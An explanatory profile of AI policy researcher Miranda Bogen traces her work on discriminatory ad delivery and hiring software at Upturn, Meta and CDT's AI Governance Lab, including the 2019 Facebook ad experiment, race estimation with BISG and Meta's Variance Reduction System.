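# Miranda Bogen: her work at Upturn, Meta and the Center for Democracy and Technology

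## Miranda Bogen's career and the founding of the AI Governance Lab

Miranda Bogen is an American AI policy researcher and the founding director of the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil liberties organisation in Washington. She studies how to detect discrimination by automated systems, how to measure it when nobody holds the necessary data, and what governments can reasonably require of the companies that build those systems.

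At Upturn, a small nonprofit, Bogen co-wrote research showing that Facebook's advertising system could produce biased outcomes. She then went to work for Facebook on reducing bias in its products, and returned to advocacy in 2023. *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026), a short profile in the telecoms policy trade publication Broadband Breakfast, covers this history under the heading "From critic to insider and back."

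Each move changed what Bogen could find out. A researcher outside a company can buy advertisements and record who receives them, but has to infer how the company's system delivered them. An employee can measure the system directly, but the employer decides how much of the result others can read. At CDT, Bogen has worked largely from what other people publish, but has had more freedom to draw her own conclusions.

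### Fairness, sensitive attributes and advertising

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether automated systems treat groups of people differently, and of how to measure and reduce the difference. The groups that matter most in law share a sensitive attribute, which is a personal characteristic, such as race or sex, that discrimination law forbids or limits as a basis for decisions. In the United States, separate federal laws cover employment, housing and credit, so research on discriminatory advertising concentrates on advertisements for jobs, homes and loans.

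A program can produce unequal results without any rule that mentions race or sex. Suppose a nursery school pays a social network to advertise a teaching vacancy to adults who live within ten miles. The advertiser's choice of who may see an advertisement is called ad targeting. Suppose also that 100,000 people fit the description, half of them women, but the school's budget covers showing the advertisement to only 5,000. The network's software picks the 5,000, typically by favouring the people it predicts are most likely to click. The platform's automated choice of which eligible people actually see the advertisement is called ad delivery.

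Now suppose that women have clicked on similar advertisements more often in the past, so the software shows the vacancy to 4,000 women and 1,000 men. A woman in the area had an 8% chance of seeing it, and a man had a 2% chance. The school didn't ask for this and may never learn of it. A rule that stops advertisers from selecting "women only" would not prevent it, because the software introduces the skew after the advertiser has chosen its audience.

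The example raises two difficulties that come up throughout Bogen's work. The first is that calculating the 8% and the 2% requires knowing the sex of the people who saw the advertisement. Social networks often ask users for their sex but seldom for their race, and a company that started collecting data on race to check for discrimination would be storing exactly the information that could be used to discriminate. The second difficulty is choosing a fair baseline, which more data will not settle. Women made up 80% of the people who saw the vacancy and 50% of the people eligible to see it, which looks like a large skew. But if most of the trained nursery teachers in the area are women, the school might say that trained teachers are the right comparison, and against that baseline the skew could nearly vanish.

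### From UCLA to Upturn

Bogen earned her first degree, in political science and Middle Eastern and North African studies, at the University of California, Los Angeles. She then earned a master's degree at the Fletcher School, Tufts University's school of international affairs, where she concentrated on international technology policy. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, gives these details in its speaker biography, *Miranda Bogen*. Bogen produced her most technical studies in teams with people trained in computer science.

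Bogen was a fellow at the Internet Law and Policy Foundry, a programme for people early in careers in technology law and policy. She joined Upturn as a policy analyst and later became a senior policy analyst. Upturn is a nonprofit research and advocacy group that studies how technology affects civil rights in areas such as hiring, housing, credit and policing. Its staff investigate the tools that companies and public agencies use and take their findings to regulators, lawmakers and civil rights organisations. Such groups usually have no inside access to the systems they study, so they rely on public documents, interviews and experiments they can run as ordinary customers.

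Her main co-author at Upturn was Aaron Rieke, the managing director. The two wrote a report on hiring software, which Upturn published in December 2018. In 2019 they joined computer scientists in an experiment on Facebook's ad delivery.

Bogen also co-chaired a group on fairness, transparency and accountability at the Partnership on AI. Large technology companies set up this nonprofit in 2016, and it brings them together with academics and advocacy groups. The post put her in regular contact with industry staff before she joined Meta.

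### Facebook, later Meta

Bogen was policy manager for artificial intelligence and machine learning at Meta, according to *Miranda Bogen*, a biography from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP). The biography lists her employer as Facebook, a name the parent company dropped in October 2021, so she had probably joined by then. She advised AI product and research teams on fairness and inclusion. IAPP's report on the Lab's launch adds that she was also the policy lead on fairness and equity.

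Bogen's titles at Meta suggest that she was a policy specialist who advised product teams and, on some projects, worked closely enough with them to count as a contributor. Later descriptions make the job sound somewhat broader. ITIF credits her with guiding the strategy and implementation of responsible AI practices, and with "driving large-scale efforts" to measure and mitigate bias in the company's products. Broadband Breakfast says she "led responsible AI strategy at Meta". ITIF lists several projects she worked on, including benchmarks for bias and robustness, methods for measuring racial disparities while protecting privacy, and the use of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error against a score) to make outcomes more equal in products that affect access to economic opportunity. The last of these fits the Variance Reduction System, Meta's system for bringing the audience that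 sees an advertisement closer in sex and estimated race to the eligible audience.

Kevin Bankston's account of his time at Meta gives some idea of how policy staff could influence products there. Bankston, who was Meta's AI policy director and later Bogen's colleague at CDT, joined the company in 2019, founded its AI policy team and stayed for four years. He told Bryant, in *After Meta, Bankston furthers 'responsible AI development' with CDT*, that the work consisted of writing principles for decisions about AI, clarifying how the company reviewed its products, and giving product teams somewhere to take their harder questions. He credited much of what he achieved to a senior manager, Rob Sherman, who backed him when he argued for something unpopular. This is only Bankston's account of his own team, but it suggests that fairness work at Meta depended partly on who was in charge, which made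 it fragile.

### The AI Governance Lab

CDT was founded in 1994. Just Security's *Alexandra Reeve Givens*, a biography of CDT's chief executive, describes it as a nonpartisan nonprofit whose lawyers, policy experts and technologists lobby governments and argue before courts in the United States and Europe, and also work with technology companies on their policies and product designs. CDT therefore advises some of the companies it wants governments to regulate.

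CDT announced the AI Governance Lab on Monday 23 October 2023. Givens spoke at a Senate forum on AI the next day, and CDT was expecting a White House executive order on AI and the British government's AI Safety Summit the following week. In its newsletter that Friday, *AI Regulation Heats Up* (2023), CDT said the Lab would engage directly with AI companies and with bodies that bring companies and outside groups together, support public interest advocates, and guide policymakers on standards and good practice.

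The Lab's funding came from the Ford Foundation, the Open Society Foundations and the Siegel Family Endowment, among others, according to Biometric Update's *New public policy group forms to address AI risks*. The outlet expected the Lab to work on auditing, bias mitigation and safety protocols. Bogen said in a launch statement that the Lab would look for "practical solutions that policymakers and industry can apply" to protect the people most at risk from AI systems.

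Bogen became the Lab's director, and Bankston became a senior advisor. He had spent most of his career at advocacy groups rather than companies like Meta. He started at the American Civil Liberties Union, then spent nearly ten years at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, where he was a lead counsel in lawsuits over the National Security Agency's warrantless wiretapping. He then moved to CDT, where he ran the free expression project in 2012. Bryant describes him as leading the Lab alongside Bogen, but CDT's titles indicate that she heads it.

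Two more CDT employees completed the early leadership team, the research fellow Gabriel Nicholas and the senior technologist Hannah Quay-de la Vallee. Center for Democracy & Technology's *CDT AI Governance Leadership Team and Lab Advisory Committee* also names four outside advisers, who serve in a personal capacity:

- Deb Raji, a fellow at the Mozilla Foundation, known for audits of commercial facial recognition
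- Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that organises public testing of AI models
- Irene Solaiman, head of global policy at Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models
- Dave Willner, a fellow at Stanford who had earlier run trust and safety at OpenAI

Most of these people had built, tested or policed such systems themselves, and the Lab's purpose was to draw on that experience. Bogen told IAPP that people tend to think only the companies building AI can supply AI expertise. She and Bankston had gained some of that expertise at Meta and meant to share it with advocates. "We want to counterbalance that conversation and empower the broader community," she said.

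She also complained that the debate focused too much on high-level principles. Almost everyone could agree on those, she said, but the implementation would determine whether a rule held AI developers to account. In the nursery school example, it is easy to agree that "advertising systems should not discriminate," but that principle leaves open whether the duty falls on the school or the network, which audiences to compare, and how the network should find out its users' race.

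Bankston made the same argument about legislation. He wanted people to ask how governments should regulate a particular kind of model in a particular use, rather than whether they should regulate AI. That meant asking which risk was involved, what data and technology exist to reduce it, and what would get a company to deploy them. He told Bryant that very broad proposals were likely to waste a lot of people's time and effort. His example was Meta, where the US Department of Housing and Urban Development had sued over alleged bias in ad delivery and the company had to find a way to detect and reduce that bias without demographic data on its users. He did not think the European Union's imminent passage of its AI Act meant the United States had to hurry. The United States might follow the European law as a model, or try something else to avoid duplicating it. He also wanted regulators to keep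 working on the AI systems people already use every day while considering existential dangers.

A company that wants to avoid regulation can also say that the details are unsettled and that nobody yet knows what is practical. Bankston himself told Bryant that "we don't know what is practical or impractical" when it comes to finding and reducing risks, though he added that he wanted sensible regulation as soon as possible. His better answer to this objection is that people who have worked inside a company can tell when it is bluffing about what it cannot do, and can also say so when it is telling the truth. That seems right, but such knowledge goes out of date, and in 2023 the Lab's two leaders had both acquired theirs at the same company.

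CDT listed guidance for policymakers among the Lab's main jobs, while Bankston told Bryant that the Lab was less concerned with influencing policymakers directly than with working out practices and standards that could later support a policy proposal. The Lab has since produced both kinds of work, including research on documentation, auditing and machine unlearning (techniques meant to remove the influence of particular data from a trained model) and commentary on bills.

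The Lab's staff has changed since its launch. Amy Winecoff, who has a doctorate in psychology and neuroscience and had built recommendation systems for online shops, wrote with Bogen on AI documentation at CDT. She had left by March 2026, when she became senior technologist at the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research institute at Georgetown University, according to the institute's *KGI welcomes Amy Winecoff as Senior Technologist* (2026). That September, Bogen, Anna-Maria Gueorguieva and Matt O'Shaughnessy published the Lab's survey of plans for outside testing of AI systems, Center for Democracy & Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026).

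CDT has also won a $500,000 grant for work on AI governance from Humanity AI, a joint programme of several foundations, according to Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*. The grant went to CDT, not specifically to the Lab.

Bogen may have taken on a second post. In September 2026, Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, described her only as director of the governance lab. In November, Broadband Breakfast called her both founding director and chief technologist, in a sentence that could refer either to the Lab or to CDT as a whole.

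## Upturn: studying hiring tools and Facebook advertising from outside

Bogen's early work at Upturn was mostly about the police. In March 2018, for example, she checked whether the public had been able to watch body camera footage of the previous year's fatal police shootings, and found that too often it stayed hidden. According to Upturn's list of publications, *Our Work*, she wrote mostly about online advertising and hiring software from that spring onwards. Upturn usually relied on public documents and experiments, but she and her co-authors also compared the laws that determine which companies know their customers' race and sex.

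### Hiring software

In *Help Wanted*, Rieke and Bogen (2018) reviewed the predictive tools that vendors were selling to American employers. They went to industry conferences, studied product interfaces, and read marketing material, technical documentation and academic research. They did not test any products on applicants. They also did not try to work out which employers used which tools, because an outsider usually can't tell. They chose products as examples and warned that the details would soon be out of date.

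"Help Wanted" describes hiring as a funnel, a series of small decisions that each remove some people. Software rarely picks the person who gets the job, but it often rejects people automatically, and much of this happens early in the hiring process.

Some hiring tools are used for sourcing, the search for applicants. When an employer gave an applicant a "thumbs up" on the job board ZipRecruiter, the software looked for similar users and invited them to apply. ZipRecruiter said this raised the share of applicants whom employers liked from one in six to one in three. Rieke and Bogen pointed out that the board had probably achieved this partly by showing the job less to everyone else. A woman who often clicks on management jobs may see fewer of them because women with similar histories mostly click on junior ones. This can happen even if the software has no record of her sex.

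Employers then screen the applications. A product called Ideal graded each résumé from A to D based on the employer's past decisions. If the employer had favoured men, men would probably get better grades. Deleting names and sexes from the data doesn't solve this, because other details carry the same information. One employer found that distance from work was the best predictor of how long people stayed in the job, but distance was also strongly correlated with race. According to Upturn, Rieke and four co-authors later showed by experiment that a Facebook targeting tool could still reflect demographic biases after the company had removed demographic data from its inputs.

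HireVue sold interview software that compared applicants' recorded answers with those of successful employees. It analysed words, tone of voice and facial expressions, and gave each applicant a score from 0 to 100. Employers could automatically reject anyone below a threshold. Speech recognition often works badly for people with regional or non-native accents, and facial analysis can struggle with darker-skinned women. Better training data might fix both problems, but facial expressions such as smiling may still be unrelated to how well someone does the job.

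At the final stage, selection, Oracle's software estimated how likely a candidate was to accept an offer, and updated the estimate as the employer adjusted the salary or bonus. Such software may predict that people from a group that has been underpaid will accept less. Some places had barred employers from using applicants' salary histories so that past underpayment would not lead to lower offers, but an employer with a good enough estimate can make a lower offer without those histories.

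Rieke and Bogen concluded from these cases that bias will arise in predictive hiring tools unless someone actively works against it. They had good reasons to expect bias, but no measurements of how often it occurs or how large it is. They also couldn't say whether the software was worse than the recruiters it assisted. They accepted that prejudiced human judgment is a poor baseline and that some tools might improve on it. They liked Textio, which suggested rewording job descriptions that might put women off, and a LinkedIn feature that kept the share of women on each page of search results in line with their share of the candidates.

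Vendors said they tested for bias, but outsiders could not check. Koru, which sold personality assessments, disclosed neither its methods nor its results. Pymetrics, which assessed applicants through computer games, published the code of its bias-testing tool but did not let outside auditors examine its models. Rieke and Bogen recommended that vendors and employers disclose far more about their tools and allow independent audits. New York City later required such audits for some hiring software.

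Their legal argument, which didn't depend on product tests, is the most convincing part of the report. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to use a practice that disadvantages a protected group, even unintentionally, unless they can show that it is related to the job. Even then, an applicant can win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative. Federal guidelines from 1978 let an employer defend a test by showing that its results correlate with job performance. But machine learning works by finding correlations. If managers underrate women in performance reviews, the scores from software trained to predict those reviews will correlate very well with measured performance, and the employer can offer that correlation as a defence. Rieke and Bogen wanted the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, to consider new regulations, and wanted regulators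 and psychologists to reconsider what counts as validating a test.

Bogen put the conclusion more strongly in *All the Ways Hiring Algorithms Can Introduce Bias*, published in the *Harvard Business Review* in May 2019. Bogen wrote that most hiring algorithms "will drift toward bias by default" and that only tools that tackle deeper disparities offer any hope of promoting equity. "Drift" fits a system like ZipRecruiter's, which keeps learning from its users, better than it fits a test that the vendor builds once for each employer.

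Rieke and Bogen also warned that vendors might escape Title VII by arguing they are neither employers nor employment agencies, and that applicants might not know when software had been used to assess them. Both problems have come up in *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California that began in 2023. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to stop applicants from suing as a group, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The company calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and says there is no evidence that its AI scored the more than 15,000 people who have joined the age discrimination claim. The court will hold a hearing on the proposed class action in March 2027, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026).

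### An experiment on Facebook's ad delivery

In April 2018, Facebook said in *Making Ads and Pages More Transparent* that it would verify political advertisers and label their ads with the name of whoever had paid. It also promised to let anyone see all the ads on its platform. Rieke and Bogen examined these plans a month later in *Leveling the platform*. They evaluated the planned interface (parts of which Facebook was piloting in Canada), tested the company's advertising tools, read its technical documentation and legal terms, and interviewed researchers and journalists. They had hoped that civil rights groups would be able to audit housing and credit ads for discrimination, but they concluded that the plans fell short of Facebook's promises.

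Even a complete archive of ads would leave out who received each one, which such an audit needs. Advertisers can learn part of this because Facebook reports the sex, age and location of the people their ads reach. Hannah Masuga, a graduate fellow at Upturn, ran initial experiments. Bogen and Rieke then joined four computer scientists: Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and Alan Mislove of Northeastern University, and Aleksandra Korolova of the University of Southern California. *Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Korolova and colleagues, 2019) reports that the team spent more than $8,500 on hundreds of ads, which Facebook displayed millions of times.

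An ad may reach mostly men for several reasons. The advertiser may have asked for men. Other advertisers may have outbid it for women, since Facebook holds an auction each time it has space for an ad. Men may have clicked on the ad more, so the software learned to show it to them. Or the software may have predicted from the start that men would be interested. The team wanted to know whether the software was making such predictions, and had to rule out the other explanations without seeing inside the system.

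The team first tested how an advertiser's budget affects who sees an ad, running the same ad to the same audience with daily budgets from $1 to $50. Men made up over 55% of the people who saw it at very low budgets and under 45% at high budgets, probably because women cost more to reach and an advertiser with a small budget loses the auctions to show them ads. In the later experiments, the team gave the ads in each comparison the same budget and ran them at the same time.

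Next the team varied the ads' content. On average, the audience for a bodybuilding ad was over 75% men and the audience for a cosmetics ad was over 90% women, although the team had asked Facebook to show both to adults of any sex. The picture accounted for most of the difference. When the team swapped the two ads' pictures six and a half hours into a run, the proportions of men and women reversed within an hour. Men's and women's click rates had not changed significantly, so clicks were unlikely to have caused the reversal.

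To test this more directly, the team took five pictures likely to interest men and five likely to interest women, and made them 98% transparent. Users saw a white square, but software could still read the picture. When the team advertised to all American users, the audience was about 60% men for the invisible "male" pictures and about 45% men for the invisible "female" ones. The visible versions had similar results. People can't react differently to identical white squares, so Facebook was almost certainly classifying the pictures automatically and using the result to choose who saw them.

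Facebook did not report the race of the people who saw an ad, so the team inferred it from their location. North Carolina publishes its voter records, which include each voter's name, address and race. The team uploaded a list of about 900,000 white voters from the areas around Raleigh and Wilmington, and about 890,000 Black voters from Charlotte, Greensboro and other areas. Facebook reported how many people saw each ad in each area. If 700 viewers were around Raleigh and Wilmington and 300 were in the other areas, the team would estimate that the audience was 70% white.

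The team then advertised eleven kinds of job, from doctor to janitor, using five pictures for each. They targeted the same voters with every ad. In the most extreme cases:

- ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white
- ads for supermarket cashiers reached an audience that was 85% female
- ads for taxi drivers reached an audience that was 75% Black

The team ran every ad at the same time, with the same budget and target audience. Competition from other advertisers might make women or white users more expensive to reach, but that would affect the lumber ad and the taxi ad equally. Only the ads' content and the pages they linked to differed, so the gap between the audiences had to come from how Facebook's system handled that content. The comparison also avoids part of the baseline problem in the nursery school example. The team could show that the system treated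 two ads differently without knowing what a fair audience for a lumber job would look like or how many of the voters used Facebook.

The figures for race are less certain than those for sex, which users report themselves. In the job experiment, all the white voters lived in one set of areas and all the Black voters in another. If people around Raleigh were more interested in lumber jobs whatever their race, the results would look like racial skew. The team controlled for this in the housing ads by running each ad twice, with the areas reversed. Estimated audiences still ranged from 27% white for luxury rentals to 49% white for cheap houses for sale. The team did not reverse the areas for the job ads, so regional tastes could explain some of the gap between lumber and taxi jobs, though they seem unlikely to explain all of it.

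Readers found some mistakes in the paper. The first version said that 40–50% of the race-measurement ads went to people outside the chosen areas, when the true figure was about 10%. Martin Goodson pointed out errors in the confidence intervals, which the team recalculated without having to change its conclusions. The team also labeled its racial figures as estimates at Facebook's request.

The team's findings applied only to its own ads. They did not know how the classifier worked, or which features of a job ad had produced the skew. They also avoided calling skew wrong in itself. Men may have been more likely to click on lumber jobs, as the software predicted, and few people would object to a similar prediction for cosmetics. Job ads are different because people who aren't shown them can miss opportunities without anyone noticing. A woman can read the advertisements in a magazine aimed at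 men, but on Facebook she has no practical way to find the job ads that the software predicts she won't like, even when the employer wants her to see them.

This mattered for an ongoing legal dispute. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act gives internet platforms broad immunity for content that others publish on them, and Facebook had argued that its advertisers were responsible for where their ads went. In November 2018, Rieke, Logan Koepke and Bogen filed a brief in *Onuoha v. Facebook* arguing that the company should not have full immunity, because it helped target and deliver housing ads itself. When the housing department sued in March 2019, Facebook replied that the government had "no evidence" that ad delivery caused discrimination, and Ali and colleagues published their results within days.

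Facebook had also just agreed, in a settlement with civil rights groups, to stop advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit ads by age, sex or ZIP code. The settlement didn't change ad delivery and could even give it more influence, because advertisers who can't narrow their audience may choose a broad one and let Facebook's software decide more of who sees the ad. The team suggested remedies such as turning off the optimisation for these ads, moving them to a separate listings service, or constraining the software to meet a chosen standard of fairness. Meta later changed its ad delivery to settle the government's case.

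### Which companies collect data on race and sex

The team had needed voter records because it had no other way to learn users' race. Computer scientists had developed many techniques for correcting biased models, but much of this work assumed that the builder already knew everyone's race or sex. In *Awareness in Practice*, Bogen, Rieke and Ahmed (2019) examined how companies come to have or lack such data, comparing American rules and practices in credit, employment and health care as of 2019. Shazeda Ahmed, of the University of California, Berkeley, was then a fellow at Upturn.

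| Field | Collecting data on race and sex | When people did not answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mortgages | Required | Lenders could guess from appearance and surname |
| Other consumer credit | Mostly forbidden, except for a lender's voluntary tests of its own lending | Lenders running such a test could guess in the same way |
| Employment | Required for the staff of larger employers; federal contractors also had to ask applicants | Employers could use their records or a worker's appearance |
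| Health care | Generally allowed but not required; many insurers and hospitals collected data on race and ethnicity voluntarily | Many insurers estimated race statistically |

The oddest split is within credit, where mortgage lenders must collect data on borrowers' race but other lenders generally may not. The consumer lending law dates from 1974, and regulators feared that lenders who recorded race would use it to discriminate. The mortgage law followed a year later, in response to banks that took deposits from city neighbourhoods but would not lend there, and Congress gradually extended it to cover borrowers' race and sex. The Federal Reserve twice considered letting other lenders collect the data, and in 2003 decided against it. Lenders had objected to the cost and said the questions might put off minority applicants. Supporters replied that mortgage lenders had collected this information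 for years without the harm the Federal Reserve predicted. That is a good answer, but a voluntary scheme would have had less outside scrutiny, because mortgage lenders had to report their data to regulators, who published much of it.

The ban made enforcement harder. In 2013 federal agencies found that Ally Financial, a car lender, had overcharged more than 230,000 minority borrowers. Ally had to pay compensation, but nobody had recorded which customers belonged to a minority, so the regulator used Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates the probability of a person's race from their surname and where they live. Some white customers received cheques by mistake.

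Employers had for decades used demographic data, with little controversy, to check whether their selection procedures were excluding a group, though they could not use it to choose between applicants. Health insurers had at first believed that collecting data on race was illegal, until lawyers advised otherwise. Experts recommended that insurers use estimates of race only to compare groups and keep those estimates out of patients' medical records. Bogen and colleagues took this as evidence that companies will sometimes look for disparities without a legal order, and as a model for doing so.

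Bogen and her coauthors acknowledged that comparing laws can explain why a company lacks data but can't show that having the data makes decisions fairer. Lending to minority neighbourhoods rose after mortgage lenders began reporting borrowers' race, but the reports may only have recorded a change that was already happening. They claimed only that companies usually have to measure a disparity before they can reduce it.

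Banks and employers have a reason not to measure more than they must, because they can be liable for what they find. Technology companies had little guidance either way. A social network that began asking users their race could expect bad publicity over privacy, and if it then found a disparity it might not know how to fix it, so the easiest course was not to ask. Bogen and her co-authors suggested safeguards that might make collection more acceptable, such as storing the data separately or having a trusted outside body hold it, but they did not say which companies should collect it. Facebook had already promised, in its settlement with civil rights groups, to study bias in its algorithms. They thought this would probably be impossible unless the company collected or estimated its users' race, and in 2019 they could not tell which it would choose.

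## Meta: measuring and reducing bias from inside the company

Bogen was working at Facebook by March 2021, when the company published a blog post, *What AI fairness in practice looks like at Facebook*, credited to her and Sam Corbett-Davies, a research manager (Facebook, 2021). Over the next two years she co-wrote the company's papers on estimating users' race and on changing who sees its ads. The company published all of this work itself, so it reflects what Meta was willing to release as well as what Bogen and her co-authors found.

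### Questions for a product team

The post introduced a paper that the two had written with a dozen or so colleagues. Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness On The Ground*, sorted the questions a team should ask into three levels:

- Product: are the product's goals fair to people, and whose interests come first when they conflict?
- Policy: do the rules deal with the harms that particular groups suffer?
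- Implementation: do the software and the human reviewers apply the rules equally well to everyone?

The main example was software that removes bullying from a social network. The product question might be whether software should delete posts without human review, and the policy question whether the definition of bullying should depend on who is targeted. The implementation question is whether the system makes worse mistakes with some groups' posts. Engineers can retrain a faulty model but can't repair a badly drafted rule, and only senior managers can change a product's purpose.

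The team had a formula for deciding when software should remove a post for bullying. To minimize the overall harm from mistakes, the software should remove a post when the probability that it is bullying exceeds 1/(1 + c), where c is the harm of leaving up a bullying post divided by the harm of removing an innocent one. If a wrongful removal is nine times as harmful as a missed case, c is 1/9 and the cut-off is 90%.

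A team can also work backwards from an existing system. In an invented example, reviewers check posts that barely met the software's threshold for removal and find that 90% of group A's posts were bullying, but only 75% of group B's. In effect, the software treats a wrongful removal as nine times as bad as a missed case for group A, but only three times as bad for group B. Someone may have chosen this difference, but more likely nobody knew about it.

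Bakalar and colleagues preferred this test to the popular alternative, equal error rates. In another of their examples, doctors treat anyone whose risk of a particular cancer is above 20%. They miss 22% of the women's cancers and 43% of the men's, because a larger share of the men with the disease look low-risk. To equalise those rates, doctors would have to treat more low-risk men or fewer high-risk women, and either change would leave somebody worse off.

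That is convincing for cancer, where both kinds of mistake harm the same patient. On a social network, wrongly removing a post harms one person and missing a case of bullying harms another, so the company has to decide whose interests count for more. The test can show whether Facebook applied its decision evenly, but not whether the decision was fair. Critics were already attacking the company's larger decisions. VentureBeat covered an investigation by the journalist Karen Hao, who alleged that the Responsible AI team's work on bias helped Facebook avoid regulation that might slow its growth. Facebook could not answer that charge by measuring errors better, because the charge was about what the company chose to work on.

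### Estimating users' race

The test also requires knowing who belongs to which group. Facebook generally lacked data on race and chose mainly to estimate it. In *How Meta is working to assess fairness in relation to race* (November 2021), Alao, Bogen and colleagues described the methods the company was then piloting. The main one was BISG, the surname-and-address method from the Ally Financial case. Researchers already used it to study health care, lending and voting, according to *A calibrated BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (2023).

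BISG combines two clues:

P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(place | race)

The first term on the right is the share of people with a given surname who are of a given race. The second is the share of all people of that race who live in a given place. The analyst multiplies the two for each race, then scales the results so they add up to 100%.

In an invented example with only two groups, 60% of Americans with a certain surname are white and 40% are Black. Someone with that surname lives in a ZIP code that is home to 1 in 10,000 white Americans and 4 in 10,000 Black Americans. Multiplying each group's share of the surname by its rate in the ZIP code gives 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for white and 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 for Black. The estimated probability that this person is Black is 1.6 ÷ (0.6 + 1.6), or about 73%.

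The main source of error is that many people's surnames and addresses reveal little about their race. The formula also assumes that, among people of the same race, surname is unrelated to where they live. Meta added to the error by using a 50% cut-off, which would count the person in the example as Black and ignore the 27% chance that they are white.

Such mistakes usually make groups look more alike than they are. Suppose an ad reaches 10% of Black users and 2% of white users, a gap of 8 points. If 27% of the people in each estimated group really belong to the other, the measured rates will be about 7.8% and 4.2%, a gap of less than 4 points.

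Meta did not want to hold a list of its users' races, even an inaccurate one. It used BISG only to produce totals for large groups, and added random noise to those totals so that nobody could work out whether a particular person was in them (a technique called differential privacy). Meta also promised a voluntary survey in *Race Data Measurement and Meta’s Commitment to Fair and Inclusive Products* (Austin, 2021). Roy Austin, the company's vice president for civil rights, signed that announcement, and Bogen did not. From July 2022 some American Instagram users saw an invitation to state their race or ethnicity in the survey, which the polling company YouGov ran. Three universities and a technology company, Oasis Labs, helped to process the answers with secure multiparty computation, which lets several organisations calculate a total from fragments of data that mean nothing on their own.

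It is unclear what the noise protects. In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) pointed out that BISG is public, so anyone who knows a person's surname and ZIP code can make the same estimate. They also found that Meta had not disclosed how much noise it added. Still, other companies have adopted similar safeguards. At LinkedIn, Osoba and five co-authors (2026) combined BISG with a small survey of members' self-reported race, and protected both with encryption and added noise.

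### The housing case

A lawsuit made Meta act on its estimates of race as well as study them. The dates, most of them from the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), are also the best evidence on whether outside research led the company to change:

- 13 August 2018: the housing department files a complaint about both ad targeting and ad delivery on Facebook
- 28 March 2019: the department formally charges Facebook with discrimination
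- April 2019: Bogen and her co-authors publish their experiment on ad delivery
- 21 June 2022: the Justice Department sues Meta and settles on the same day
- 9 January 2023: the two sides announce targets for a new delivery system

The department had complained about delivery nearly eight months before the experiment appeared, so the experiment cannot have started the case. Earlier work may have helped start it. Reuters (2022) reported that the company had faced complaints about discriminatory ads since 2016.

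The experiment may well have influenced how the case ended. It gave the government published evidence for a claim that Facebook had just dismissed, and the settlement targeted the kind of skew the experiment exposed. When Meta explained its new system in 2023, it cited the experiment first among its references, as the work of "external researchers", although one of those researchers was now the explanation's lead author. But Meta (2023) also said that the system followed "more than a year of collaboration" with the two government departments. Meta launched the system almost four years after the experiment, when the settlement required it to. Most likely the research helped to define the problem, and the lawsuit forced Meta to act on it by a fixed date.

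Meta denied wrongdoing and paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum. The engineering obligations mattered more than the penalty. Meta had to stop using a tool that found housing advertisers an audience resembling their existing customers, build the Variance Reduction System (VRS) for housing ads, and agree with the government on how well the system should work. If they could not agree by the end of 2022, the settlement would lapse and the lawsuit could resume.

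### How the VRS works

Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023) gives the fullest account of the design. Bogen is the first of its nine authors, who describe it as the work of several dozen people. That year she also co-wrote a conference paper on the system with eleven others. Meta was responsible for the settlement and the later compliance reports.

The account is in Meta's voice and isn't always generous to Bogen's earlier research. An appendix cites the 2019 experiment and an AlgorithmWatch article as examples of work arguing that skewed audiences "must indicate" improper reliance on stereotypes. Bogen and her co-authors had been more careful and avoided calling skew wrong in itself.

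In its ad auctions, Meta multiplies each advertiser's bid by the estimated chance that the user will respond, adds a score for the ad's quality, and displays the ad with the highest total. Suppose a flat-rental ad has a bid of 2, a 5% chance of a response and a quality score of 0.02. Its total is 0.12, and it loses to a rival with 0.14. If the VRS multiplies the bid by 1.5, the total rises to 0.17 and the rental ad wins. (These numbers are invented too.)

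The VRS uses this lever in a loop:

1. It lets the ad run normally at first and counts a set number of impressions, meaning occasions on which somebody sees the ad.
2. It totals those impressions by the viewers' sex and estimated race, and adds noise to the totals.
3. It compares the result with the eligible audience, the people who fit the advertiser's targeting and have recently seen any ad on Meta's platforms.
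4. If the two differ, it raises the ad's bid for some viewers and not for others.
5. After the same number of further impressions, it measures again and adjusts its strategy.

Meta used reinforcement learning to train the software that chooses the adjustments. In a simulation, the software made random changes to bids and received a reward when the gap between the two audiences shrank. It receives a numerical summary of how each person has responded to earlier ads, but never the person's sex or race, and learns which summaries go with which changes in the totals. Meta accepted that the summaries probably correlate with race and sex. The system could hardly work if they didn't, so it relies on indirect signs of race.

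Privacy limits how well this works. If the system measures after every 15 impressions, an ad with 15,000 impressions allows 1,000 rounds of correction, but an ad with 150 allows only 10. Measuring more often would help small ads, but each total would cover fewer people and reveal more about them. The noise also made very small groups hard to measure, so Meta reduced BISG's six racial groups to four: white, Black, Hispanic and everyone else.

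The system tries to reduce what the settlement calls variance, which is not the variance of statistics textbooks:

Variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |share of eligible audience − share of impressions|

In the nursery school example, women were 50% of the eligible people and 80% of those who saw the vacancy. If each person saw it once, and men and women had seen the same number of ads in the previous month, the variance is ½ × (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3, or 30%. The network would have to move 30% of all impressions from women to men to match the eligible audience. To bring the variance within 10%, it could show the vacancy to at most 3,000 women out of 5,000 people, instead of 4,000.

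The second assumption matters because the settlement weights eligible people by how many ads they have seen. Someone who saw 300 ads in the past 30 days counts ten times as much as someone who saw 30.

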